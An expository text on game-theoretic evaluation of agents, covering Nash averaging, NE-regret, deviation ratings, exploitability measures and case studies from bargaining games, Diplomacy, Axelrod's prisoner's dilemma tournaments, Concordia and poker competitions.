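Duplicating an agent can change the Nash average when a table has several equilibria, although Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues state that it never does. Suppose the agents are a uniformly random player, "always paper" and "always rock". Any mixture of the random player and paper is an equilibrium. The one with the highest entropy gives each a weight of 1/2, so rock's Nash average is −1/2. If the evaluator adds a copy of the random player, the highest-entropy equilibrium gives paper and the two random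 players a weight of 1/3 each, and rock's Nash average rises to −1/3.

### What one new agent can change

If a new agent earns no more than 0 against the equilibrium mixture in a symmetric zero-sum game, that mixture remains an equilibrium. Adding many weak agents can therefore leave NE-regret unchanged while changing every score averaged uniformly over the population.

Adding a strong agent can reverse a ranking by NE-regret. In the three-strategy game of Wang and colleagues, a2 has an NE-regret of 0 and a1 has 1 when the table contains only those two. Adding a3 moves the equilibrium to a3 alone, and their NE-regrets become 5 for a2 and 2 for a1. When one agent beats all the others, as the full version of AlphaGo does in the table of seven versions that Omidshafiei and colleagues analysed, every other agent's NE-regret is what it loses to that agent, and the other agents' results against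 one another have no effect.

Small changes in the payoffs can have a similar effect, as an example from Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues shows. Suppose A beats B by 1.49, B beats C by 1.49 and C beats A by 0.02. The equilibrium uses all three, though B only 0.7% of the time, and all have an NE-regret of 0. Now suppose A beats B by 1.51, B beats C by 1.51 and A beats C by 0.02. The equilibrium is A alone, and B's NE-regret rises to 1.51. No payoff has changed by more than 0.04, which could easily be sampling error.

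Errors in the payoffs have a milder effect on the mixture itself. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues prove that if no payoff in the table is off by more than ε, the table's equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium of the table with the true payoffs. An evaluator can therefore trust the mixture to be hard to beat within the table, even when the ratings of individual agents are unstable.

### Ratings for games with more players

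Tasks can take the place of opponents in a meta-game. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues analysed how 20 agents performed on 54 Atari games, with one player choosing the agent and the other choosing the game. At equilibrium, human play tied for first with the best programs, because the player choosing games concentrated on those that were hard for the programs. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider this approach unsatisfying because it judges every agent on the hardest tasks. They prefer a three-player game in which two players choose competing agents and the third earns more by choosing tasks that separate them.

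Such a game is no longer a two-player zero-sum game, and choosing the highest-entropy equilibrium offers less protection against duplicates. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −12.

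In the equilibrium with the highest entropy, each driver swerves 11/12 of the time, and both actions earn −1/12. When the researchers listed "straight" twice, this became the equilibrium with the lowest entropy. In the other equilibria, one driver always swerves and the other always goes straight. These now had higher entropy because the driver going straight could mix the two copies. For the driver who swerves, the payoffs became −1 for swerving and −12 for going straight, although the second copy gave the drivers no new options.

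Liu, Gemp and colleagues replace ordinary entropy with a version that counts identical strategies as one. Marris and colleagues rate strategies using coarse correlated equilibria, without choosing a particular equilibrium. In these equilibria, a mediator may coordinate the players' choices, and no player can gain by committing to a single strategy in advance. A strategy's deviation rating is the average amount a player would gain by committing to it, which is never above zero. The method makes the largest of these gains as small as possible, holds it fixed, and repeats this with the rest until every strategy has a rating.

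A copy of a strategy has the same gain as the original, so adding one cannot change any other strategy's rating. In the example with the random player, paper and rock, rock's deviation rating is −1 however many copies of the random player there are. In a two-player zero-sum game with only one equilibrium, a deviation rating is NE-regret with the sign reversed.

Both groups applied their methods to language models from 2024. Marris and colleagues used results from the 18 tasks in the LiveBench benchmark and found a four-way tie for first among Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. Each model was strong on different tasks, for example Claude at writing code and Gemini at summarising. A tie at the top has the same meaning here as in the Go table, and doesn't imply that the models perform equally well on any particular task.

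Liu, Gemp and colleagues compared 17 models on 500 prompts and then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Gemini had fallen well down the Elo ranking after 250 additions, but it stayed first in the equilibrium rankings even after 500. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged the answers, and the researchers warn that it may have favoured its own. Their guarantee that added copies won't change the equilibrium rankings covers only exact copies, although the rankings changed gradually when they added near-copies.

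The choice of rating also matters when developers use ratings to decide which agents to keep. Marris and colleagues simulated this process with eight random strategies per player, repeatedly replacing the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. Both uniform scores and deviation ratings brought the population closer to equilibrium in the full game when the game was zero-sum, but only deviation ratings did so in a general-sum game.

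### Seventeen methods in two bargaining games

Researchers can also use a meta-game to compare training methods, but the same method may produce very different agents from different random seeds. In bargaining, for example, two runs may settle on different conventions for making offers. To account for this, Li and Wellman compared 14 learning methods and three simple heuristics with ten seeds for each.

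This gave them 170 agents and 14,535 distinct pairings, including each agent against itself. They estimated each payoff from 20,000 simulated games. To build one meta-game, they drew ten seeds for each method with replacement and treated the method as an even mixture of those ten agents. They then found the highest-entropy equilibrium of the 17-by-17 table and calculated the statistics. They repeated this for one million resampled tables to see how much the statistics depended on the seeds.

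In both bargaining games, two players divide a pool of three kinds of goods. The players value the goods differently and do not know each other's valuations, but the whole pool is always worth 10 to each. They take turns making offers, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The first game allows up to ten rounds and has no penalty for delay. The second allows up to 30, but every round has a 12.5% chance of ending the game, and a deal loses 6.5% of its value with each round.

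| Method | NE-regret without time pressure | Rank | NE-regret with time pressure | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-NaD with search during play | 0.002 | 1 | 0.000 | 1 |
| Gumbel search | 0.010 | 2 | 0.005 | 2 |
| R-NaD | 0.045 | 3 | 0.045 | 3 |
| AlphaZero-style search | 0.092 | 4 | 0.075 | 4 |
| Fictitious co-play | 1.116 | 14 | 0.360 | 6 |
| Tough | 1.801 | 15 | 4.542 | 17 |
| Soft | 3.189 | 16 | 1.918 | 15 |
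| Random offers and replies | 4.274 | 17 | 4.161 | 16 |

The same four methods led in both games. R-NaD is a self-play method that other researchers had used to reach human-level play in the board game Stratego. The other three use search, which looks ahead through possible continuations before each move. Search reduced NE-regret in every case where Li and Wellman tested a method with and without it. The order of the top two is uncertain, since the 95% interval for Gumbel search in the first game is 0.010 ± 0.046. The fifth-placed methods were well behind, at 0.354 in the first game and 0.294 in the second.

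The lower ranks depended much more on the rules. Fictitious co-play trains an agent to respond well to partners of different skill levels, and its agents tended to agree to deals. It came last among the learning methods in the first game but sixth overall in the second, which rewards quick agreement. "Tough" never accepts an offer and always demands a division best for itself, so it gets something only if the other player gives in. Under time pressure, it did worse than random play. "Soft" accepts everything, and its NE-regret fell by about 40% in the second game.

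Uniform scores sometimes ranked methods differently from NE-regret. One method, which added search to a standard self-play learner, had the third-highest uniform score in the first game but ranked eighth by NE-regret. Li and Wellman attribute such differences to success against weak strategies.

Li and Wellman also counted how often each arrow appeared in the best-response graphs of the resampled tables. Many methods had arrows to themselves, or self-edges, meaning that the best reply to a method's agents came from the same method. These were noticeable for the two plain self-play learners, which Li and Wellman note fits earlier evidence that self-play agents adapt too closely to their own play. But R-NaD with search had frequent self-edges in both games and still ranked first. Fictitious co-play and neural fictitious self-play, which both train against an even mixture of opponents, had no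 strong self-edges.

Resampling may contribute to self-edges. When a method plays itself, on average about 19% of the matches pair two strategies from the same training run, which have already learned to deal with each other. With very many seeds, this share would be close to zero.

Li and Wellman trained 170 agents, using ten seeds for each of 17 methods. With only one seed per method, they could have ended up with any of 10¹⁷ different tables, and couldn't have told whether a result was typical. Even with ten seeds, the uncertainty is large for some methods. In the second game, the final agents from one version of PSRO had an NE-regret of 0.906 ± 0.213, which does not clearly separate them from the three methods ranked immediately above and below. Little of this uncertainty comes from the simulated matches, since payoffs between 0 and 10 have a standard error of at most 0.035 after 20,000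 games.

Resampling seeds cannot correct for the choice of methods. Several of the 17 methods differ only in whether they use search, and in a general-sum game, including related strategies may affect which equilibrium has the highest entropy. Li and Wellman acknowledge that the highest-entropy equilibrium is not always unique.

Most importantly, an NE-regret of zero does not rule out better strategies outside the table. R-NaD with search was almost always among the best of the 17 choices against the equilibrium mixture, but an eighteenth method might do better against that mixture or change the equilibrium. Li and Wellman therefore also used reinforcement learning to train new agents to respond to each method's strategies. Most methods reliably came close to equilibrium by this test, although it can miss any deviation that the new agents failed to learn. Pooling strategies from several training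 runs in a combined game is another partial check, which can reveal profitable deviations missing from each run's own table.

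## Games in which players also have interests in common

In a zero-sum game, an opponent's gain is always the evaluated agent's loss, so one number measures both. In a negotiation or an alliance, both sides can gain or both can lose, so an evaluator has to decide whether to look for the opponent that earns the most for itself or the one that harms the agent most.

### Earning the most and doing the most harm

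The restricted best response is still the member q of the reference population that gets the highest payoff against π, u(q, π). The member most harmful to π is the one that leaves π the lowest payoff, u(π, q). Outside zero-sum games, these can be different members.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how far apart they can be. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the match lasts ten rounds and the evaluated agent is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

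| Opponent | Opponent earns | Tit-for-tat earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 |
| Cooperate, then defect in round ten | 32 | 27 |
| Always defect | 14 | 9 |

The opponent that defects only in round ten is a best response to tit-for-tat among all possible strategies. An opponent that defects while tit-for-tat is cooperating gains 2 points immediately, but tit-for-tat defects in the next round, and the opponent then loses at least 2. Tit-for-tat can retaliate in this way against any defection except one in the last round.

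Always defecting harms tit-for-tat the most, because whenever an opponent cooperates, tit-for-tat gets at least 3 points in that round and can lose at most 1 point in the next round as a result. Either measure therefore reaches its full value if the list includes both the last-round defector and the constant defector.

The appropriate measure depends on which opponents the agent will face. A rival that wants points would defect only in the last round, while a saboteur would defect throughout, giving up 18 of its own points to lower tit-for-tat's score by another 18.

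### How a longer list can make an agent look better

Adding members to a reference population can never lower the best payoff that any member earns, and it can never raise the payoff that the most harmful member leaves to π. But an evaluator may instead want to know what π earns against the restricted best response, because a self-interested rival would choose that strategy. This payoff can go up or down as the list grows:

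| Reference population | Highest payoff of any member | Tit-for-tat's payoff against that member | Tit-for-tat's lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| Always defect, last-round defector | 32 | 27 | 9 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Always cooperate, last-round defector | 32 | 27 | 27 |

If the list contains only the constant defector, tit-for-tat gets 9. Adding the last-round defector raises this to 27, because a self-interested opponent earns more by defecting only in the last round than by defecting throughout. If the list instead starts with an opponent that always cooperates, adding the last-round defector lowers tit-for-tat's payoff from 30 to 27. The payoff against the restricted best response is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on what π would earn against an unrestricted self-interested opponent.

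A short list can also miss a serious weakness, as it can in zero-sum games. Suppose the agent always cooperates and the list contains only "always cooperate" and tit-for-tat. Both players get 30 in every match, so the agent looks safe. If the last-round defector is added, it gets 32 and the agent gets 27, the same scores as when the agent plays tit-for-tat. Only the constant defector distinguishes the two agents, because it earns 50 from the one that always cooperates and leaves it with 0.

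The exploiter's payoff also needs a baseline. An opponent that earns 30 against tit-for-tat has not exploited it, since two copies of tit-for-tat earn 30 each. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, subtract what a player would earn by using π like everyone else. In a symmetric two-player game, exploitability is then

max over all q of u(q, π) − u(π, π).

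This gives 50 − 30 = 20 for the agent that always cooperates, 32 − 30 = 2 for tit-for-tat, and 10 − 10 = 0 for the agent that always defects, since the best response to constant defection is to defect as well. The constant defector is the least exploitable of the three, yet two copies of it earn only a third as much as two copies of tit-for-tat. Outside two-player zero-sum games, zero exploitability means only that no player gains by being the first to switch, and an NE-regret of zero in Li and Wellman's bargaining games is similarly limited in meaning.

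### Why relative population performance has no single value

Relative population performance is a single number only if all equilibria between the two populations give the same payoff, and in Battle of the Sexes they don't. Suppose each population contains one agent that plays A and one that plays B. The first population gets 8 if both sides play A and 10 if both play B. In a third equilibrium, both sides mix and each gets 40/9, about 4.4. The first population's relative performance could be any of these three numbers.

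The first population can still guarantee itself a payoff of 40/9 here too. But that is a good forecast only if the opponent would rather keep the first player's payoff low than collect 8 or 10 for itself.

*Pick Your Battles* (Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) extends a measure of a population's diversity to games that aren't zero-sum by first subtracting the population's performance against itself from the payoffs. In Battle of the Sexes, the result would depend on which equilibrium was used to calculate that performance.

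Even when there is only one equilibrium, a larger population can do worse. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, where an extra option never hurts the player who has it. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma above, suppose the first population contains only tit-for-tat, and the second contains the last-round defector and the constant defector. The second side chooses the last-round defector, and the first side gets 27. If we add a constant defector to the first population, the first side will always choose it, because it earns 10 against the other constant defector, where tit-for-tat earns 9, and 46 against the last-round defector, where tit-for-tat earns 27. The second side then has no reason to cooperate, so it defects throughout too, and the first side's payoff falls from 27 to 10.

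### Diplomacy and sampled best response

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. A player wins by controlling most of the 34 supply centres. The players write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. Researchers often study the "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk.

In Diplomacy, the seven players' scores add up to 1, so seven identical agents average 1/7, or 14.3%. But any two players can gain together at the expense of the other five. Suppose France orders an army from Paris into Burgundy, with support from its army in Marseilles, while Germany tries to enter from Munich. France has two units to Germany's one and gets in. If Italy attacks Marseilles, the support fails and neither army enters, so Germany and Italy can stop France only by acting together.

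Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, estimate that a turn has between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ possible combinations of orders, far too many to search. Their method, sampled best response, approximates a best response to π as follows:

1. Sample a few sets of orders that the other six players might give if they all use π.
2. Sample some candidate orders for the responder from a chosen policy.
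3. Work out the position that each candidate would produce against each of the sampled sets, and have a neural network estimate the responder's chances from there.
4. Play the candidate with the highest average estimate.

The method looks only one turn ahead and chooses only from the candidates it has sampled, so its score against six copies of π is a lower bound on what a best response would get.

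Anthony and colleagues used this method both to train agents and to exploit them. In iterated best response, each new agent learns to beat the previous one. They also tried two forms of fictitious play, in which each new agent responds to all the earlier ones. One form trains a network to imitate the average of all the responses so far, and the other trains it to imitate only the newest response.

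Each agent played against six players from a reference population. One population consisted entirely of DipNet, an earlier program trained to imitate human players. The other was an even mixture of 15 agents trained by variants of the method being tested. The agents soon beat DipNet, and their results against it then levelled off, but they improved steadily against the mixture.

They also measured exploitability with two versions of sampled best response. The few-shot exploiter uses only a few samples of the agent's play and networks trained without it. The stronger exploiter also uses the agent's network to generate candidate orders and evaluate positions. The table gives both estimates for exploiters that used four samples of the other players' orders.

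| Training method | Score against six DipNets | Score against the mixture | Few-shot exploitability | Exploitability with the stronger exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play, average response | 26.4% | 9.3% | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Iterated best response | 20.7% | 16.4% | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Fictitious play, newest response | 19.4% | 17.6% | 0.14 | 0.41 |

The three methods rank in opposite orders against the two reference populations. The results also depend on the exploiter. Under the few-shot test, fictitious play with the newest response looks about half as exploitable as the version with the average response, but the stronger exploiter gained more from the newest-response version.

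Neither population contained agents built to exploit the agents under test, and progress against these populations was a poor guide to exploitability. Few-shot exploitability fell during training, but the strongest exploiters' results changed little. Anthony and colleagues give 48%, more than three times parity, as an example of these exploiters' scores.

They also warn that an agent can score well on few-shot exploitability without being good at the game. Suppose all six copies follow a fixed script and unite to defeat anyone who departs from it. An exploiter that has seen only a few samples of their play will probably depart from the script and lose. The test measures how well six copies resist an outsider with each other's help, which a single copy among six strangers would not have.

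### Trained responders and human experts

Gray and colleagues built SearchBot, a Diplomacy agent that starts from a "blueprint", a network trained to imitate human play. Each turn, it computes an approximate equilibrium over likely orders for all seven players and plays its own part of it. In 116 anonymous games on a Diplomacy website, its average score was 26.6%, and it ranked in the top 2% of players.

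SearchBot looks unexploitable when the only opponents are the other programs in the study. The best of these scored 11.1% against six SearchBots, which is below parity. Over 35 games, two of the world's leading players averaged 5.7% against six SearchBots, compared with 22.5% against six copies of the blueprint and 39.1% against six DipNets. They played SearchBot last, when they had the most practice.

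Gray and colleagues then trained exploiters by reinforcement learning. SearchBot took at least a minute per turn, too slow for training, so they trained a faster network to imitate it and trained exploiters against this clone. The exploiters scored at least 42% against six copies of the clone and at least 54% against six copies of the blueprint. Subtracting parity gives an exploitability of at least 0.28 for the clone and 0.40 for the blueprint. The human experts had exploited the blueprint by only 0.08. The clone is weaker than SearchBot, and Gray and colleagues think SearchBot is almost certainly much less exploitable, but they could not measure by how much.

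These exploiters may also have fallen well short of a best response. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained exploiters against their agent DORA in a two-player version of Diplomacy. DORA beat top human players in this version, with an average score of 78% after a correction for luck. An exploiter trained by Gray and colleagues' method won 77.0% of its games against DORA. Another, which started from DORA's networks and continued DORA's training procedure with DORA held fixed as the opponent, won 90.5%.

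### When agents learn different conventions

With seven players, a low score can mean that an agent doesn't know the others' conventions. DORA learned the full game without any human data. A single SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs, but a single DORA scored only 11.0% against six SearchBots. When Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA again from a different random seed, a single copy of each version scored 7.5% and 3.2% against six copies of the other, well below parity.

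Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the training runs probably reached different equilibria. For example, two allies may have to agree on which one attacks and which one supports, and either arrangement works if both expect it. An agent that expects the other arrangement will fail to coordinate, even if it plays well otherwise.

This complicates both uses of a reference population. SearchBot's 1.1% against six DORAs does not show that DORA is hard to exploit, because SearchBot had not learned how DORAs work together. And DORA's 11.0% against six SearchBots may be a poor guide to how it would do among players that share its conventions. Another of Bakhtin and colleagues' agents, which started from human play, scored 36.3% against six SearchBots but only 3.2% against six DORAs, so an evaluator with only one of these populations would have judged it very differently depending on which one it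 was.

### Axelrod's tournaments

The best-known tests of strategies against a pool of opponents in a game with shared interests are two tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. Researchers submitted programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each program played every other, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport entered, won both tournaments by earning the highest average score.

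The first tournament had 14 entries and matches of exactly 200 rounds, so two players who always cooperated would get 600 each. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) gives the full table of scores. No entry earned more than 600 against tit-for-tat, although defecting only in the last round would have earned 602. Two entries earned 600 and left tit-for-tat with 595, which is the result of defecting in the last two rounds, one round too early to profit. The most harmful entry, Joss, left tit-for-tat with 225 and earned 230. Constant defection would have left tit-for-tat with 199.

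The pool therefore came within 2 points of the best response to tit-for-tat and within 26 of the greatest possible harm, although nobody had built an entry specifically to beat it. The tournament ranked programs by their average score against all opponents rather than by either of these figures, so the winner depended heavily on which other programs had entered.

Eight of the entries were "nice", meaning they were never the first to defect. They did almost equally well against one another, so their order depended on the rest of the field. Rapoport and colleagues point out that two other programs, Downing and Graaskamp, largely determined this order. Axelrod called such programs kingmakers. Tit-for-tat scored 597 against each of the two, while no other nice entry scored more than 433 against Graaskamp. Without these two programs, tit-for-tat's average falls from 504 to 490, the lowest of the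 eight, and Nydegger's program moves from third place to first with 515.

Rapoport and colleagues also changed the format by dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. They repeated this for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit-for-tat won 11.0% of these tournaments, compared with 30.0% for the program by Tideman and Chieruzzi that had originally come second. The scores between programs stayed the same, so the different result came entirely from the format.

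### Entrants who tried to exploit

The second tournament came closer to a test against deliberate exploiters. Axelrod (1980), in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, writes that the 62 entrants could draw on the results of the first tournament. Some concluded that they should submit forgiving programs, and others that they could gain by exploiting such programs. One of the latter, Tester, defected in the first round to see how the other program would respond. If the other program ever defected, Tester responded by cooperating and then played tit-for-tat. Otherwise it settled into defecting every other round.

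Tester could exploit a program that retaliated only after two defections in a row. Every two rounds, Tester earned 8 points instead of the 6 from mutual cooperation, and its victim earned 3. The forgiving program would have won the first tournament, but it came 24th in the second. Tester came only 46th, because most programs punished it. The exploiters lowered other programs' scores without earning much, so they were more like harmful opponents than best responses.

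A rule change also removed the only profitable way to exploit tit-for-tat, because players no longer knew how long a match would last. Under the announced rules, each round had a 0.346% chance of being the last, so a player who defected would gain 2 points but almost certainly lose 3 in the next round. No strategy could earn more on average against tit-for-tat than one that always cooperated.

*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) restored the surviving programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry, a more elaborate relative of tit-for-tat that had originally come third, won 31%, so a different set of random numbers could easily have produced a different winner.

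They then added one to four newcomers, trying every such combination drawn from 209 more recent strategies. Tit-for-tat still won between 61% and 85% of the tournaments, depending on the number of newcomers. The original field was highly cooperative, with an average cooperation rate of 75%, and a few newcomers barely changed that rate.

Changing most of the field had a much larger effect. When Knight and colleagues entered all 272 strategies in one tournament, a strategy trained by an evolutionary algorithm won, and most of the other leaders had also learned by playing. They cooperated with one another and appeared to exploit weaker strategies. Borufsen's program ranked highest of the original entries, at 16th. It also beat tit-for-tat in the original field when the researchers added a 1% chance that any move would flip by accident.

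A tournament's rules can also keep exploiters out of the pool. In the tournament described in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 176 strategies played matches of 200 rounds, and tit-for-tat did not win any of the 50,000 repetitions. The organisers left out strategies that defect on the last round, because players were not supposed to know the length of a match. The rule is reasonable for a contest, but it excludes the exact best response to tit-for-tat.

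### Unfamiliar partners

Tournaments let researchers design an entry to suit the opponents they expect. Later benchmarks prevent this by using a held-out population. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes Melting Pot, a test suite for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which separates each test into two parts. The "substrate" is the physical world and its rules, and the agents may practise in it. The "background population" is a set of other players they have never met. Most of the games have about eight players, and the agents cannot learn during the test.

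In *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a test usually mixes unfamiliar background players with familiar members of the population being evaluated. This reveals agents that cooperate only with partners they trained with, as DORA apparently does. But every training method faces the same background players, so none of those players can be a response to the particular agents under test. Garnelo and colleagues argue for a higher standard, under which a finite set of evaluators estimates worst-case performance well if, for any agent, it includes a member that can exploit that agent about as well as any strategy could.

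The 2024 Concordia contest applied Melting Pot's approach to language-model agents submitted by 25 teams. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The agents bargained over fruit, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between two villages, chose a pub with friends and played social dilemmas on a reality show. All used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed only on the code around it.

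Each test in the contest had one of two forms. In resident mode, copies of the submitted agent were the majority and played with a few outsiders. In visitor mode, a single copy joined a majority of outsiders. The exploitability tests in Diplomacy resemble resident mode, with six copies of the agent and one outsider, but they measured the outsider's score instead of the agent's.

Smith and colleagues based the outsiders on common human behaviour, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperating only with those who cooperate. Most outsiders favoured cooperation, but some final tests included players that did not, to see whether the agents could adapt when there was nothing to gain from cooperating. The leading submissions also played one another. Their designers had built them to do well with strangers, and none of the outsiders had trained against a particular submission.

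The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in each test and 1 is the highest. Only five did clearly better than a simple baseline agent that tried to act rationally. The agents had particular trouble in tests that required persuading others or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Gemma 2 dates from 2024 and was small even then, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

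The scores also don't measure how much a determined exploiter could have gained. An agent that nobody exploits can still score poorly because it misses chances to cooperate, and one that scores well among cooperative partners may be as exploitable as "always cooperate". Several teams reported that their agents scored much higher in the practice tests, where the teams could see the results and adjust their code, than in the 14 held-out tests. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have overfitted to the practice scenarios.

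## How much stronger exploiters have found

In repeated rock-paper-scissors, the 43 reference bots won about three-quarters as much as trained exploiters did. The difference can be far larger in other games. One poker program lost more than 300 times as much to an exploiter that knew its strategy as it had lost to the winner of a tournament. Stronger exploiters have also changed the rankings of agents and training methods, which matters more to an evaluator who has to choose between them.

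### Pooling strategies from several training runs

Wang, Ma and Wellman tested the combined game in Leduc poker, where they could check the answer by calculating exact best responses. They compared three versions of PSRO, which differ in the mixture of existing strategies that each new strategy is trained against. Double oracle uses the equilibrium mixture, and fictitious play uses the uniform one. Projected replicator dynamics finds its mixture by simulating an evolving population in which no strategy dies out.

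They ran each method three times and collected 150 strategies per player from each run, which gave the combined game 1,350 strategies per player. Its payoff table has about 1.8 million entries, and the separate runs had filled only a ninth of them. The original runs used 1,000 simulated games per entry, so filling the rest the same way takes about 1.6 billion games.

At successive stages of each run, the researchers found the equilibrium of the run's own payoff table. They then measured the players' total regret over all possible strategies (the true regret) and over only the 1,350 strategies in the pool. Some equilibria with high true regret had very little regret in the pool. The ranking also changed, with fictitious play having higher true regret than its rivals but lower regret in the pool.

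Wang, Ma and Wellman attribute the reversal to one-sided exploitation. If one method's strategies can exploit another's but not vice versa, the pool favours the first method. This can mislead, as it does in their three-strategy game from earlier. If one method has found only a1 and another only a2, the pool favours a2 because it beats a1, even though it loses more heavily to a3, which neither method has found.

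However, one-sided exploitation is not always misleading. If a3 did not exist, the pool would be the whole game and a2 would be the better strategy. The results within the pool would be the same either way, so an evaluator cannot tell from them whether the ranking is right.

Wang, Ma and Wellman also suggest that fictitious play's strategies are harder for the other methods to exploit because they are trained against a uniform mixture of opponents. The design of the test may have helped fictitious play as well. Once double oracle has found an equilibrium, it trains its next strategy to beat that equilibrium and adds it to the pool, so the pool contains a dedicated exploiter for almost every double-oracle equilibrium under test. Fictitious play trains its next strategy against the uniform mixture instead, so the pool contains no strategies trained specifically to beat its equilibria.

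An evaluator can correct this imbalance by training a new responder against every mixture under test. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies agents that learn from recorded games, does this for the last 20 mixtures from a run, or for all 40 in some experiments. It then adds the responders to the combined game and estimates every payoff again from 1,000 games. By contrast, *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models* (2023) measures regret only against strategies that the competing methods have already produced.

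### Exact best responses to competition programs

In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) calculated exact best responses to programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The game was two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states. A computer examining three billion states a second would take about ten years to visit them all.

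Their method gets the same answer with much less work by following only the bets and the shared cards, which both players can see. At each point, it looks up how the program would act with every hand it might hold. The program's actions don't depend on the responder's cards, so one lookup covers all of the responder's possible hands, up to 1,326 of them. Sorting the hands by strength makes it faster to compare them at the end of a deal, and merging equivalent suits makes the tree 21.5 times smaller. The remaining work would take one processor 76 days, but it splits into 24,570 independent parts, so 72 processors can finish it in just over a day.

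The table compares each program's exploitability with its losses to Rockhopper, the top-ranked program in the competition. Both are measured in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per game. A player who always folds loses 750.

| Program | Loss to Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | 3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | 1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | 7 ± 2 | 237 |
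| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | 37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | 9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | 77 ± 5 | 422 |

None of the other six programs beat Rockhopper, so its restricted exploitability within this group is 0. Its true exploitability is 300, more than twice that of either Hyperborean program, which drops it from first place to fourth. The order of the other six hardly changes. PULPO and GS6 swap places, as do the two Hyperborean programs, although the difference between the Hyperborean programs' losses is within the margin of error. Losses to Rockhopper were therefore a reasonable guide to the order of these six, but they understated each program's exploitability by a factor of at least five.

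PULPO ranked low in the table but won the competition's other event, which rewarded total winnings against all the entrants. Johanson and colleagues explain that, unlike the other programs, it was not designed for low exploitability. It used a pure strategy that won more from weak opponents.

Most programs of this kind simplify the game by treating similar hands as identical, find an approximate equilibrium of the simplified game, and then use it in the real one. Opponents limited to the same simplification are another restricted class, and measuring exploitability against them can also rank strategies wrongly. Polaris, which played a match against humans in 2008, had five component strategies. One of them, Pink, was an equilibrium of its simplified game. Another, Orange, came from a version of that game that paid 7% extra for winning, so it was not an equilibrium of the game without the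 bonus. Yet Orange was less exploitable than Pink in the real game, at 227 compared with 235.

Johanson and colleagues found a similar conflict during training. As their algorithm approached an equilibrium of the simplified game, exploitability within that game kept falling, but true exploitability fell quickly and then rose slowly. They describe this as a form of overfitting.

### Local best response in no-limit poker

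No-limit Texas hold'em is too large for an exact calculation, so Lisý and Bowling estimated exploitability with local best response, which plays actual hands against a bot. Before each decision, it uses the bot's strategy to work out how likely the bot is to hold each possible pair of cards, given the bot's actions so far. For every available bet, it calculates the chance that the bot will fold and the average result if the bot stays in and nobody bets again. It then chooses the most profitable action.

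Local best response played against Slumbot and Act1, two of the top three programs from the 2016 competition, and against two earlier programs called Hyperborean. Matches among the top three had all been decided by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Local best response won at least 3.18 big blinds per hand from each of the four programs, at 97.5% confidence. Each program would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand.

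| Bot | 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only | Highest result with any setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 619 | 5,062 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 574 | 4,675 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 763 | 3,763 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,429 | 3,302 | 3,302 |

The exploiter does much better when it only checks or calls in the first two rounds. Without this restriction, it makes large bets too early, because it assumes that nobody will bet again and so doesn't account for the value of waiting for more information. These bets also lead the bot to fold before it has put much money into the pot.

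The ranking depends on when the exploiter starts betting. Act1 looks more than three times as exploitable as Slumbot if the exploiter bets from the start, but less exploitable if the exploiter waits. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, so Lisý and Bowling take the higher figures, 3,302 for Act1 and 4,020 for Slumbot, as evidence that the less exploitable program can lose a direct match. However, both figures are lower bounds, so Act1's true exploitability could be higher than Slumbot's.

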